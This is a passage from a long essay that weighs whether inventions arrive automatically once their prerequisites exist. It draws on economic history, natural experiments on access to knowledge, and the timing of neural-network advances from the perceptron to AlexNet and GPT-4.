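Robert Allen thinks that theories like Mokyr's explain the supply of inventions but neglect the demand for them. As The Roots of Progress summarises his case, people adopted many of the major inventions when and where local prices of labour, energy and capital made them profitable. Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so machines that replaced workers with fuel were worth developing there first. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny would have returned about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India.

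He gives coal a similar role. The first steam engines burned more than 40 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, so hardly anyone would run one except beside a coal mine. Britain had such mines, which gave its engineers a reason to keep improving the engine. By the late nineteenth century, good engines needed only about two pounds and were worth using almost anywhere.

Allen's theory fits the view that progress is automatic better than Mokyr's does, since almost anyone facing British prices had a reason to mechanise. But it requires particular prices, which depended on British geology and on trade that might have gone elsewhere. In his account, an ancient or medieval inventor could have understood the spinning jenny and still had no reason to build it.

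Much of the dispute is about whether wages were high. Allen's figures for London relied on building records, and in 2018 the historian Judy Stephenson argued that these recorded what contractors charged customers, not what they paid their workers. She estimated that actual pay was 20–30% lower. Allen replied that London wages remained high by international standards. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that the women and children who spun by hand earned very little. This is more damaging to Allen's argument because the spinning jenny saved their labour.

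Kelly and colleagues add that the English were better fed than the French and got more done in a day, so English labour didn't cost more for the same work. The Last Crusade mentions the historian Christine MacLeod's count, in which only 3.7% of British patentees gave saving labour as their aim. That figure probably understates the motive, since it was risky for patentees to say that their machines would put people out of work.

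The county comparison is weaker evidence against Allen than it first appears. Textile mills grew up where wages were low. But if most of Britain had higher wages and cheaper coal than other countries, these prices could explain why mechanisation happened in Britain, while low wages determined where in Britain it happened. Only comparisons between countries can settle whether they do. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2018), in *Review Essay*, calls the timing, location and cause of the Industrial Revolution "unsolved puzzles", so basing a theory of progress on any one solution would be unwise.

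### A long acceleration

Jason Crawford doubts that the Industrial Revolution needs a special cause. He argues in The Roots of Progress that technology has been accelerating since the Stone Age. The earliest stone-working techniques produced about 10 millimetres of cutting edge from each gram of stone, and some of the most advanced produced 25. He uses estimates that the world economy grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the Stone Age, a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and several percent in the industrial age.

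Crawford's explanation is a set of half a dozen feedback loops. For example, a richer economy can afford more research, better science produces better instruments, and cheaper transport creates larger markets that repay larger investments. Kremer's model has one such loop, between population and ideas. Growth driven by feedback loops is slow for a very long time and then fast, so somebody looking back will always find that most of the progress was recent, even if nothing unusual happened.

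The threshing machine is his main example. Threshing separates grain from the rest of the plant, and for thousands of years people did it by hand or with animals. English royal documents mention the idea of a threshing machine as early as 1636, and medieval millers already used water power to saw wood and pump bellows. But early threshing machines bruised the grain or fell apart. As late as 1800, according to one source, a single workman, Stevenson, had built almost all the threshing machines in England. Farmers adopted them widely only around the middle of the nineteenth century, by which time machine shops could make precise parts and railways could deliver the product.

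Crawford lists what a medieval inventor would have lacked, including machine tools, investors, newspapers to advertise in, a postal service and patents. The list usefully corrects the idea that an invention depends only on earlier inventions. It also makes it easier for people who think progress is automatic to explain away a delay, since they can point to a missing bank or road. Crawford cannot imagine such a delay lasting more than a few years today, but it is as hard now as it was in 1300 to list useful machines that nobody has built.

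Estimates of ancient world output also depend heavily on estimates of population, so the long curve partly reflects how many people there were. The world curve can be smooth even if some regions surged ahead and then stopped. Crawford himself says that progress is "not automatic or inevitable" and that history contains many episodes of stagnation and collapse. His feedback loops explain why the modern world advances faster than the medieval one, but not why Britain took off before China, which had more people and for a long time had better technology.

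### Song China

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China was probably the most inventive society in the world. Its people used gunpowder, magnetic compasses, paper money and printed books, and smelted iron with coal. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that they made about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, nearly as much as all of Europe made in 1700, although later scholars have questioned his method. In the 1090s the official Su Song completed an astronomical clock in a tower about 12 metres tall, which a water wheel drove in regular steps. A handbook from 1313, soon after the dynasty fell, describes a water-powered machine that spun hemp on 32 spindles, compared with eight on Hargreaves's first spinning jenny.

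Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that China's income per person rose and fell for centuries without a lasting increase, and dropped in the eighteenth century as the population grew.

This seems to show that preservation isn't enough. Chinese printers produced books for centuries before Gutenberg, and many technical texts survived, including Su Song's illustrated description of his clock and the handbook with the spinning machine.

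Defenders of the dependence view can reply, with some justification, that the texts survived but the understanding did not. When invaders from the north captured the Song capital in 1127, they carried off Su Song's clock, and it eventually stopped working. The Song court, which had fled south, tried to build another and failed, even with help from Su Song's son. Song and early Yuan mathematicians had developed powerful methods for solving equations, but by the sixteenth century Chinese scholars could no longer follow them. In Burja's terms, the tradition had been dead for several hundred years when Mei Juecheng worked out what the old books meant in the eighteenth century, after learning algebra that Jesuit missionaries had brought from Europe.

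Few people had access to China's Yongle Encyclopaedia, which preserved a vast amount of earlier writing in more than 11,000 volumes. More than 2,000 scholars finished it in 1408, and it existed as a single manuscript in the imperial palace until scribes made one copy in the 1560s. The original has disappeared, and only about 4% of the work survives. By contrast, publishers sold about 25,000 sets of the *Encyclopédie* before the French Revolution.

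But poor transmission doesn't explain what happened to the spinning machine, which wasn't hard to understand. It twisted long hemp fibres that workers had already joined end to end. Cotton, which replaced hemp as the main material for ordinary clothing, has short fibres that must be drawn out as they are twisted, and the machine could not do this. Someone would have had to invent a way to do it, as Hargreaves and Richard Arkwright later did. The historian Mark Elvin suggested that few people had a reason to try, because labour in China was cheap and materials were scarce. This resembles Allen's explanation, with the prices reversed.

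Invasion is the other obvious explanation. The Song lost their northern ironworks in 1127 and the rest of their territory to the Mongols by 1279. Wars on that scale would have hurt any economy, but China later had long periods of peace, and Song inventions did not set off another burst of progress during them.

Mokyr gives more weight to attitudes. The Mises Institute summarises him as saying that Chinese norms favoured harmony and continuity over experiment. That can't be right as a general claim, because the Song had much the same traditions and invented a great deal. A better version of the argument focuses on the exams for government posts. From 1313 to 1905, with interruptions, candidates had to master one philosopher's commentaries on the Confucian classics. The most able young men therefore spent years carefully preserving an old body of thought, and had little to gain by improving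 it or by studying machines.

### Whether preservation is enough

Two equations make it easier to see what preservation can do in a theory like Mokyr's. Let *P* be the number of techniques people use, and *K* the number that their understanding of nature could support:

yearly change in *P* = *a* × (*K* − *P*)

yearly change in *K* = *b* × *P* − *d* × *K*

Here *a* is how quickly people exploit what they understand, *b* is how much each technique adds to their understanding, and *d* is the share of understanding they lose each year. In the long run, *P* and *K* settle into growing at the same rate, *r*. The first equation then gives (*r* + *a*) × *P* = *a* × *K*, the second gives (*r* + *d*) × *K* = *b* × *P*, and multiplying them together gives

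(*r* + *a*) × (*r* + *d*) = *a* × *b*

If *a* is 5% a year, the long-run results are as follows:

| What techniques add to understanding (*b*) | Yearly loss (*d*) | Long-run change a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | −0.5% |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1% | 2% | −0.8% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.4% |
| 1% | 0 | +0.9% |

Without feedback, people invent until they have used up what they understand and then stop, even if no knowledge is lost. This is roughly Mokyr's account of the world before 1750. With feedback, growth continues as long as *b* is larger than *d*, so better preservation can turn decline into growth, as in the simpler model of discoveries and losses.

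In this model, progress requires that people not lose knowledge faster than they gain it, but preservation alone isn't sufficient. The model is too strict in one respect, since Hargreaves and Crompton improved spinning a good deal without understanding nature any better. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *d*.

History supports the second half of this answer better than the first, since neither Europe nor China industrialized soon after they began printing books. Something else must have changed in eighteenth-century Britain, perhaps feedback from science, the supply of artisans, prices, institutions or several of these.

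No society has managed a sustained take-off while losing knowledge quickly, so there is no comparable test of whether preservation is necessary. The dependence view predicts that none would, but there have been very few independent take-offs, perhaps only one. A country also doesn't have to preserve knowledge itself if it can get it from others. Later industrialisers borrowed heavily from Britain, and Japan's government changed what its people could read within a few years instead of a few centuries by paying for translations of Western technical books.

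## Invention when access to knowledge changes

England had far more books in 1750 than in 1500, but it also had more people and more money, so economists can't tell from its history how much the books contributed to invention. They try to get round this problem with natural experiments. They look for an event, such as a war or a change in the law, that gave some people access to existing knowledge or took it away, for reasons unrelated to how inventive those people were. People whose access didn't change then serve as the comparison.

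The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a war stops foreign journals from arriving. Chemists, who relied on them, go from ten papers a year to six, while biologists, who didn't, go from eight to seven. Judging by the biologists, the war seems to have reduced everyone's output by about one paper, so the chemists lost the other three because they lost the journals. This assumes that the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount if the journals had kept coming. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' output moved in parallel before the war. The study of the *Encyclopédie* compared French cities in a similar way, but people chose to subscribe to the *Encyclopédie*, whereas few of the chemists would have chosen to lose their journals.

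### The scientific boycott after 1914

Before the First World War, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, and scientists elsewhere read their work soon after it appeared. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured how much the war delayed journals, using the dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on each new issue. A German chemistry journal that used to arrive in 26 days took about 500 in 1917, while the British journal *Nature* went from 10 days to 27. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926. Germany had sent 174 mathematicians to the international congress of mathematicians in 1908, but the organisers invited none in 1920 or 1924.

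Clancy took his figure for the fall in citations of enemy work from this study. The fall probably happened because most scientists hadn't seen the new enemy papers. Hostility is a less likely explanation, since they went on citing enemy papers from before the war at much the same rate.

To find out whether this affected scientists' own work, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. The calculation has four steps:

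1. For each field in each country, find the share of prewar references that went to top papers from what became the enemy side. A top paper is one of the most cited 1% in its field, counting citations up to the present.
2. Count each scientist's papers in 160 leading journals for every year from 1905 to 1930. Express the count in standard deviations, a measure of spread, so that fields with different publishing habits are comparable.
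3. Compare each scientist's output after 1914 with the same person's output before, and subtract the change that all scientists experienced.
4. Estimate how much further output fell in fields that had relied more on top enemy papers.

The result, relative to scientists who had relied on top papers from their own country, was

change in yearly output = −1.727 × share of references to top enemy papers

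Italian physicists were among the most dependent. Their estimated loss was 0.27 standard deviations, which implies a share of about 15.6% (0.27 ÷ 1.727). In physics, that meant 0.28 fewer papers a year per scientist, a fall of 55%. American biochemists had relied on German research much more than American biologists, and they published about 33% less than expected from the comparison with biologists.

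The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate of −1.727 has a margin of error from about −0.5 to −3.0, so the loss for Italian physicists could have been anywhere from roughly 15% to 95%.

War disrupts research in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tested several of them. Their estimate barely changed when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. They found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that scientists who relied on foreign research had died at unusual rates. These scientists had also been gaining on their colleagues before 1914, so their later decline didn't continue an earlier trend.

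The main weakness is that scientists who relied on research from friendly countries had an estimated loss about half as large as those who relied on enemy research, although journals from friendly countries arrived only a few weeks late. The estimate for the first group is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, or to distinguish clearly from the larger loss. If the loss was real, late journals can't explain it. Cancelled meetings might, since only seven large international congresses took place between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914. If they don't, relying on foreign research may have been a handicap in wartime for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

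The most important work also seems to have suffered. Before the war, a scientist in a field that depended on enemy research had about a one in a thousand chance each year of publishing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination. The estimated fall was about as large as the chance itself, but the sample included only 234 nominees, so this estimate could easily be too high. The effect on technology was smaller. Iaria and colleagues looked for new words in the titles of papers, such as "magnetron", which an American physicist introduced in 1923 and which appears in 997 later patents. Scientists who had relied on enemy research coined fewer words that inventors later used.

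### Cheaper German books

In 1942, during the Second World War, the United States began letting American publishers reprint German-owned science books under the Book Republication Program. Biasi and Moser's *Effects of Copyrights on Science* reports that prices fell by 25%. Some American libraries already had copies, so the program made existing knowledge easier to get, lowering what Mokyr calls access costs, without adding to what people knew.

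Biasi and Moser (2021) compared the reprinted books with Swiss science books, which the programme didn't cover. They also compared citations by authors writing in English with citations by authors writing in other languages. The American Economic Association reports that the reprinted books gained about 0.2 English-language citations a year, an increase of 67%. The percentage is large because the starting number was small. It implies that a typical book went from about 0.3 citations a year to 0.5. An earlier version of the study covered 334 reprinted books, which together would have gained fewer than 70 citations a year at that rate.

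Publishers presumably chose to reprint books they expected Americans to want, so citations might have risen anyway. But Biasi and Moser found that citations rose more for books whose prices fell further, and rose most in places whose libraries obtained the reprints, including some of the less wealthy ones. A general revival of interest in German science would be less likely to produce this pattern. The effect was especially strong in mathematics, perhaps because mathematicians need little equipment apart from books.

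A harder problem is that a citation shows only that somebody used a book. A mathematician who couldn't afford the German textbook might have proved the same theorem using a Swiss one. Biasi and Moser's other measures partly address this. The number of new PhDs also grew more in areas closer to the reprinted books, and more American patents drew on knowledge the books contained. These results suggest that cheaper books led to more research, though some of the students might otherwise have studied somewhere else.

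### Libraries full of patents

Inventors who want a patent must disclose how their invention works. Before the Internet, other people had to get hold of the patent document to learn from it, which was much easier in some cities than in others. The US patent office expanded its network of patent libraries after 1975. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) found that patenting near a new library rose by 8–20% compared with similar regions.

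Library openings make a good experiment because patent protection is national. When a patent library opened in one city, inventors there had the same rights as inventors elsewhere and differed only in how easily they could read other people's patents. They began to draw more on ideas from outside their region and on a wider range of technologies. The rise in patenting was largest in technologies whose patents are more informative, and Furman and colleagues found that it disappeared once the Internet arrived, as expected if access to documents had caused it.

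The study's main weakness is that a city might have acquired a patent library because its inventors were becoming busier and asked for one. Comparing the city with similar regions reduces this problem but can't rule it out. A library could also have helped people write successful applications for things they had already invented. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because it wouldn't explain why people used more distant ideas. Even so, the increase in patents may overstate the increase in inventions.

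Collections of living material may have a similar effect. Iaria and colleagues cite 2011 research in which Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern found that scientists were more likely to build on biological materials once a resource centre held them and distributed samples.

### Technical books in Japanese

A patent library is little use to people who can't read the patents. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. They found that in 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

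Japanese readers were not much better off, and translation was slow because Japanese had no words for most of the new machines. When the lord Shimazu Nariakira obtained an English book on cotton spinning, his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu couldn't read it, so a translator in Nagasaki spent a year translating it into Dutch. Ishikawa's mill, the first modern cotton mill in Japan, opened in 1867, eleven years after Shimazu hired him.

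The government paid for English–Japanese dictionaries, which appeared in 1862 and 1871 and gave translators a common set of terms. For the telegraph, they could use *denshin* ("electric message"), which combines two Chinese characters that every literate Japanese person already knew. At least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government at some point. Japanese translators had translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total had reached 608 by 1900.

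Soon afterwards, manufactured goods rose from about a fifth of Japan's exports in 1883 to around 60% by 1896. Much else changed in Japan during these years, so Juhász and colleagues looked at which industries grew. They measured how closely the wording of English technical manuals for each industry matched the wording of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Manuals on textiles matched closely, while manuals on charcoal didn't, which suggests that textile manufacturers had much more to learn from British inventions than charcoal makers did.

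In Japan, industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster. They had no such advantage until about 1890, soon after Japanese readers gained a large technical literature. The pattern was similar but weaker in places where people spoke one of the four main technical languages, and on average there was no such pattern in other places.

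Juhász and colleagues argue that earlier reforms can't explain such a late change, because most of the important ones, including new banks, taxes and telegraphs, were in place by 1875. The argument is weaker for schools. The share of eligible boys attending school rose from 40% in 1874 to 91% in 1890, so the literate workforce arrived at about the same time as the books. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who could pass on the tacit knowledge that the books left out. The books probably mattered a great deal, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the other changes, because only one country tried them all together.

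The study is about adoption. British inventors had built spinning machines a century earlier, so translation determined where people used them but not whether anyone invented them.

### Secret patents

Between 1940 and 1945, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, most often in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all the orders at the end of the war. Gross (2022) used this episode in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study what happens when a government hides new inventions from other inventors.

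A patent application from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one from 1945 might stay secret for only a few months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), drawing on an earlier version of the study, reports that later inventors cited the secret patents filed in 1945 about 15% more than those filed in 1940. This comparison is hard to interpret by itself, because radar and electronics had advanced far by 1945 and the inventions from that year may have been more useful.

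Besides restricting access to knowledge, secrecy orders kept inventors from selling their inventions freely or defending their patents. AI laboratories that choose to keep their methods secret don't face these restrictions. Firms that received orders moved their patenting into other classes of technology and were still avoiding the affected classes in 1960, fifteen years after the secret patents became public. They may have worried about losing their rights again. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Gross concludes that secrecy "reduced and delayed" later inventions that built on the secret ones, but his results can't separate the effect of lost knowledge from the effect of lost profits.

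### Later, elsewhere or never

The five studies found that people with better access to knowledge invented, published or manufactured more than people with worse access. These findings are about how fast work gets done and who does it. None of the studies found an invention that people failed to make because they lacked access, so someone who thinks progress is automatic could accept all these results.

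The comparisons can't even show that the total went up. Suppose there are two equally large groups of cities, each producing 100 patents a year. After one group gets patent libraries, it produces 15% more than the other. Perhaps the first group now produces 115 patents and the second still produces 100, in which case the libraries have added 15. But if the first produces 107 and the second 93, the gap is also 15% and the libraries have added nothing. They have helped inventors in some cities to get there before inventors in others, or drawn inventors away from them. Each study has its own version of this problem:

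| Study | What changed | Where an opposite change could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Iaria and colleagues | Fewer papers by scientists who had relied on enemy research | Scientists in neutral countries, and those too young to hold a post in 1914 |
| Biasi and Moser | More citations of reprinted German books | Other books that the same authors would have used |
| Furman and colleagues | More patents near new libraries | Cities without a library |
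| Juhász and colleagues | Faster growth in industries that could use British technology | Competing manufacturers in other countries |
| Gross | Fewer patents in classes with many secrecy orders | The classes that firms moved into |

Complete displacement seems unlikely for ordinary research because it would require somebody else to be close to the same result, which Clancy's figures suggest is rare. Displacement is more plausible for major inventions, since Potter found that several people had often succeeded or nearly succeeded in inventing them. It is also hard to see who would have made up for the work lost after 1914. Both sides lost access, so German scientists who had relied on British or French research were in the same position as the American biochemists. Average output fell during the war and the boycott, though the fighting must have caused some of the decline.

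Even without displacement, slower work can lead to the same inventions, but later. Suppose a discovery has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the average wait is ten years. If everyone working on it loses access to important research and becomes a third less productive, as the American biochemists apparently did, the chance falls to 6.7% and the average wait rises to 15 years. If it is the first of three such discoveries, each dependent on the last, the average wait for the third rises from 30 years to 45.

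The delay depends heavily on how many people lose access. If those cut off had been doing only a fifth of the work, total effort falls by about 7% and the average wait rises from ten years to 10.7. The reply therefore works very well when one country or company loses access and there are plenty of capable people elsewhere. It works less well when nearly everyone loses access at once, as in the thought experiment about fission, or when the people cut off include most of those who could have made the discovery. In those cases the defender can still say that the invention will come eventually, but can no longer claim that events hardly affect its timing.

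Secret patents offer a rough test of how quickly other people would have found the same things. If inventions soon follow their prerequisites no matter who is working on them, outsiders should have reinvented some of the secret ones before the war ended. According to VoxEU, terms that were new in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until after the war. This is only weak evidence against prompt rediscovery, because an outsider who made the same invention might have called it something else or received a secrecy order too. Five years is also a short time for rediscovery. At Clancy's rates, only 10–14% of ordinary ideas and 41% of important ones would be rediscovered in that period.

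These experiments also provide little evidence about permanent loss, because the knowledge survived in every case. Harvard eventually received its German journals, and the patent office published the secret inventions. A temporary interruption may still have lasting effects, since the scientists who had relied on enemy research remained behind in 1930, four years after the boycott ended. However, Iaria and colleagues followed only people who had posts by 1914, many of whom were nearing retirement by 1930. Younger scientists, who could read the German journals from the start of their careers, may have caught up.

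## What set the timing of past AI advances

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. People show it examples instead of writing rules for it, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its answers. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but neural networks didn't come to dominate AI until after 2012, and every leading chatbot now runs on one.

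One explanation for when the advance happened is that computers had to become fast and cheap enough, after which somebody was bound to succeed. Another is that a few small groups kept an unpopular method usable, and without them nobody would have known what to do with the faster computers. Both could be partly true, so it helps to ask how much later the advance would have come without the faster computers, and how much later without the groups.

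### Waiting for faster computers

In the 1970s, most AI researchers thought their field lacked ideas rather than hardware. John McCarthy, one of its founders, believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that AI researchers' computers had been stuck at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for 20 years, and stayed there for another 15.

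Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware its researchers can get. To estimate how much hardware they would need, he started from the human eye, as he explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
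3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. The forecast has held up well, since AI systems now write, program and prove theorems, though robots still lag far behind.

Moravec's arithmetic could be badly wrong without changing his forecast date much. His first estimate, which compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits, was a trillion operations a second, about a hundredth of his later figure. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows a hundredfold in about ten years. Hardware is therefore a good guide to the decade in which something becomes possible, but it is too imprecise to reveal shorter delays, such as those that losing a few research groups might well cause. The forecast's success also doesn't show that hardware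 was enough, because people kept improving the software too.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a related conclusion from 70 years of AI research: general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Researchers tend to work as if their computers will never get faster, which makes building in knowledge look like the better choice. But vastly more computation becomes available in slightly longer than a typical project takes. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

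If Sutton is right, AI researchers could have forgotten much of what they knew with little loss, because faster computers made their handcrafted rules for chess, grammar and vision obsolete. But his lesson is about which methods succeed, and somebody must still have a general method ready when the faster computers arrive. In 1975, few experts would have guessed that this method would be neural networks.

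### Checking the date of GPT-4

OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 in 2022. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model that good first became available around 2020. They don't show the calculation, but one can reconstruct something like it.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for three months. At about $12,000 each, the chips would have cost $300 million. Nvidia began selling the A100 in 2020 and earned about $6.7 billion from data centres that financial year, so that many chips would have equalled less than 5% of those sales. 2020 is therefore a reasonable date for when enough hardware was available to train GPT-4.

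One could also defend 2018 as the date when training GPT-4 became feasible. Nvidia's previous chip, the V100, was about 40% as fast, so the training would have needed some 62,000 of them. At $10,000 each, they would have cost about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2019. A government that badly wanted GPT-4 could have bought that many. The date depends on how much of the world's supply one developer could plausibly have obtained, and Barnett and colleagues don't say what they assumed.

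A bigger problem is that any such calculation assumes the methods of 2022. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers published in 2017, and an older type would have needed far more compute to perform as well. The date when there was enough compute therefore depends partly on what people had already invented.

Still, a gap of two to four years is short. Google and Anthropic also had models of similar ability within about a year of GPT-4's release in March 2023, so OpenAI's absence would probably not have delayed the technology for long. By then, however, its rivals knew such a model could be built.

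### The perceptron controversy

Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what a machine with one layer of adjustable weights can and can't do. For instance, it can't output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *t*, then *t* can't be negative, because the machine must output no when both inputs are off. *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*, because it must output yes when either input is on alone. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ also exceeds *t*, so the machine wrongly outputs yes when both are on.

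A second layer solves this problem, but in 1969 neural-network researchers had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert doubted that extra layers would help much.

Little in the proofs applied to networks with several layers. Even so, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that AI researchers widely took them as a reason to give up on neural networks of every kind. Olazaran attributes this largely to the success of symbolic AI, whose researchers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Its main centres, at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and around 1960 they monopolised access to computers. Digital computers, which carry out one instruction after another, also suited symbolic programs better than networks whose units all work at once. Several early neural machines were partly analog, but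 by about 1965 most customers preferred digital computers.

Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before he and Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, which "put a stop to those". Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences competing for DARPA's money, and pointed out that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do.

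*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the official story, in which proofs of the perceptron's limits showed that neural networks had no future, came from symbolic AI's rise to authority. Olazaran is persuasive that people concluded more from the proofs than the proofs justified. His treatment of the outcome as almost entirely social is less persuasive, because the critics had fairly asked how to train several layers and Rosenblatt's side couldn't answer.

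Research on neural networks continued on the margins of AI in the 1970s. Among those who kept working on them, Olazaran lists Geoffrey Hinton and Teuvo Kohonen in Europe, Stephen Grossberg in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Much of this work had moved into neuroscience and psychology, where the opinion of AI researchers presumably mattered less. It was stronger in Europe than in America, and the mathematician James Lighthill gave it as much attention as symbolic AI in his 1973 report on British AI. In 1980 Fukushima published a pattern-recognition network that became a forerunner of the most successful image-recognition systems.

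### The repeated invention of backpropagation

Backpropagation is a method for training neural networks with several layers. After the network produces an output for an example, the method works backwards from the error, layer by layer, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

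Engineers including Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson worked out the main idea behind backpropagation around 1960, for problems such as finding the best flight path for a rocket. In 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the general computing method without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his Harvard thesis in 1974 and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it by 1985. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a short paper in 1986.

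Backpropagation is better evidence that ideas get rediscovered than most cases of multiple discovery, because several of its discoverers worked in different fields, shared little background beyond calculus, and seem not to have read one another. Without Rumelhart's group, the method would still have been known by 1986, because at least three other people had already found it.

The history of backpropagation is poor evidence that inventions come promptly. Neural-network researchers had needed a way to train networks with several layers since the 1960s, and a general method was published in 1970, but they didn't widely adopt it until 1986. Like Mendel's theory, it was available before people in the right field recognised what it could do.

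But the neglect may have delayed progress less than those dates suggest. Training AlexNet, the network that won over the field in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. This would have taken about 15,000 years on the 1 MIPS computers that Moravec complained about. A reader commenting on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* wrote that engineers could have built special hardware for neural networks 20 years earlier, but that it would have used an unaffordable amount of silicon.

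Smaller neural networks were useful long before AlexNet. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes, and by the late 1990s its successors were reading more than 10% of the cheques written in the United States. With an earlier start, uses like these might have arrived a few years sooner, but AlexNet still couldn't have been built in the 1980s.

### AlexNet and the price of computing

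Neural networks were popular in the late 1980s and then fell out of favour again. By 2000 most researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which were easier to train, had a clearer theory and often performed as well. A few institutions kept funding neural-network research. Bell Labs employed LeCun until the 1990s, and Swiss public money supported Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it began funding a small programme he directed, whose members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The sums were modest, but they let the groups meet and train students.

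Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet with him for the 2012 ImageNet competition. Competitors used 1.2 million labelled photographs to train programs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. The 2010 winner got all five guesses wrong on 28.2% of pictures, and the 2011 winner on 25.8%. AlexNet did so on 15.3%, and the 2012 runner-up on 26.2%. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet for five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, which were graphics processors (GPUs) made for video games and sold for about $500 each.

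In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. AlexNet suggests that the typical computer matters more. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the best supercomputers could reach a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. If we count each arithmetic operation as an instruction, AlexNet's two graphics cards had a peak speed of about three million MIPS. So computers roughly fast enough to train AlexNet existed 14 years before anyone trained it. But researchers would have struggled to get weeks on one of them for an unpopular method, and nobody had yet collected enough labelled pictures. By 2012, a graduate student could get the same computing power for about a ten-thousandth of the price.

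Nvidia released software in 2007 that made its graphics cards much easier to use for scientific work, and its best cards of 2008 were only two or three times slower than Krizhevsky's. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet in 2009. AlexNet came about three years after the last of these prerequisites, about the same gap as for GPT-4. Both cases support the claim that inventions come soon after their prerequisites, but in both, people who already understood neural networks were ready to do the work.

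Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software people happen to have, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks failed for decades and then succeeded for this reason. Training a network and drawing a game's scenery both require the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, so video game buyers had funded the development of a chip, the GPU, that was almost ideal for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team trained a very large network for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 ordinary processor cores. The next year Adam Coates and his colleagues trained one of about the same size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs.

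Hooker's argument supports the view that hardware determined when neural networks succeeded, but it makes the date look less inevitable. If gamers had wanted a different kind of chip, training might have become cheap years later. Her argument also suggests that good ideas may be neglected now. Her example is capsule networks, a Hinton design that runs poorly on today's chips. Papers describing such an idea will probably survive, but if nobody can test it properly, few people will learn to use it well.

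### Dividing the credit between compute and ideas

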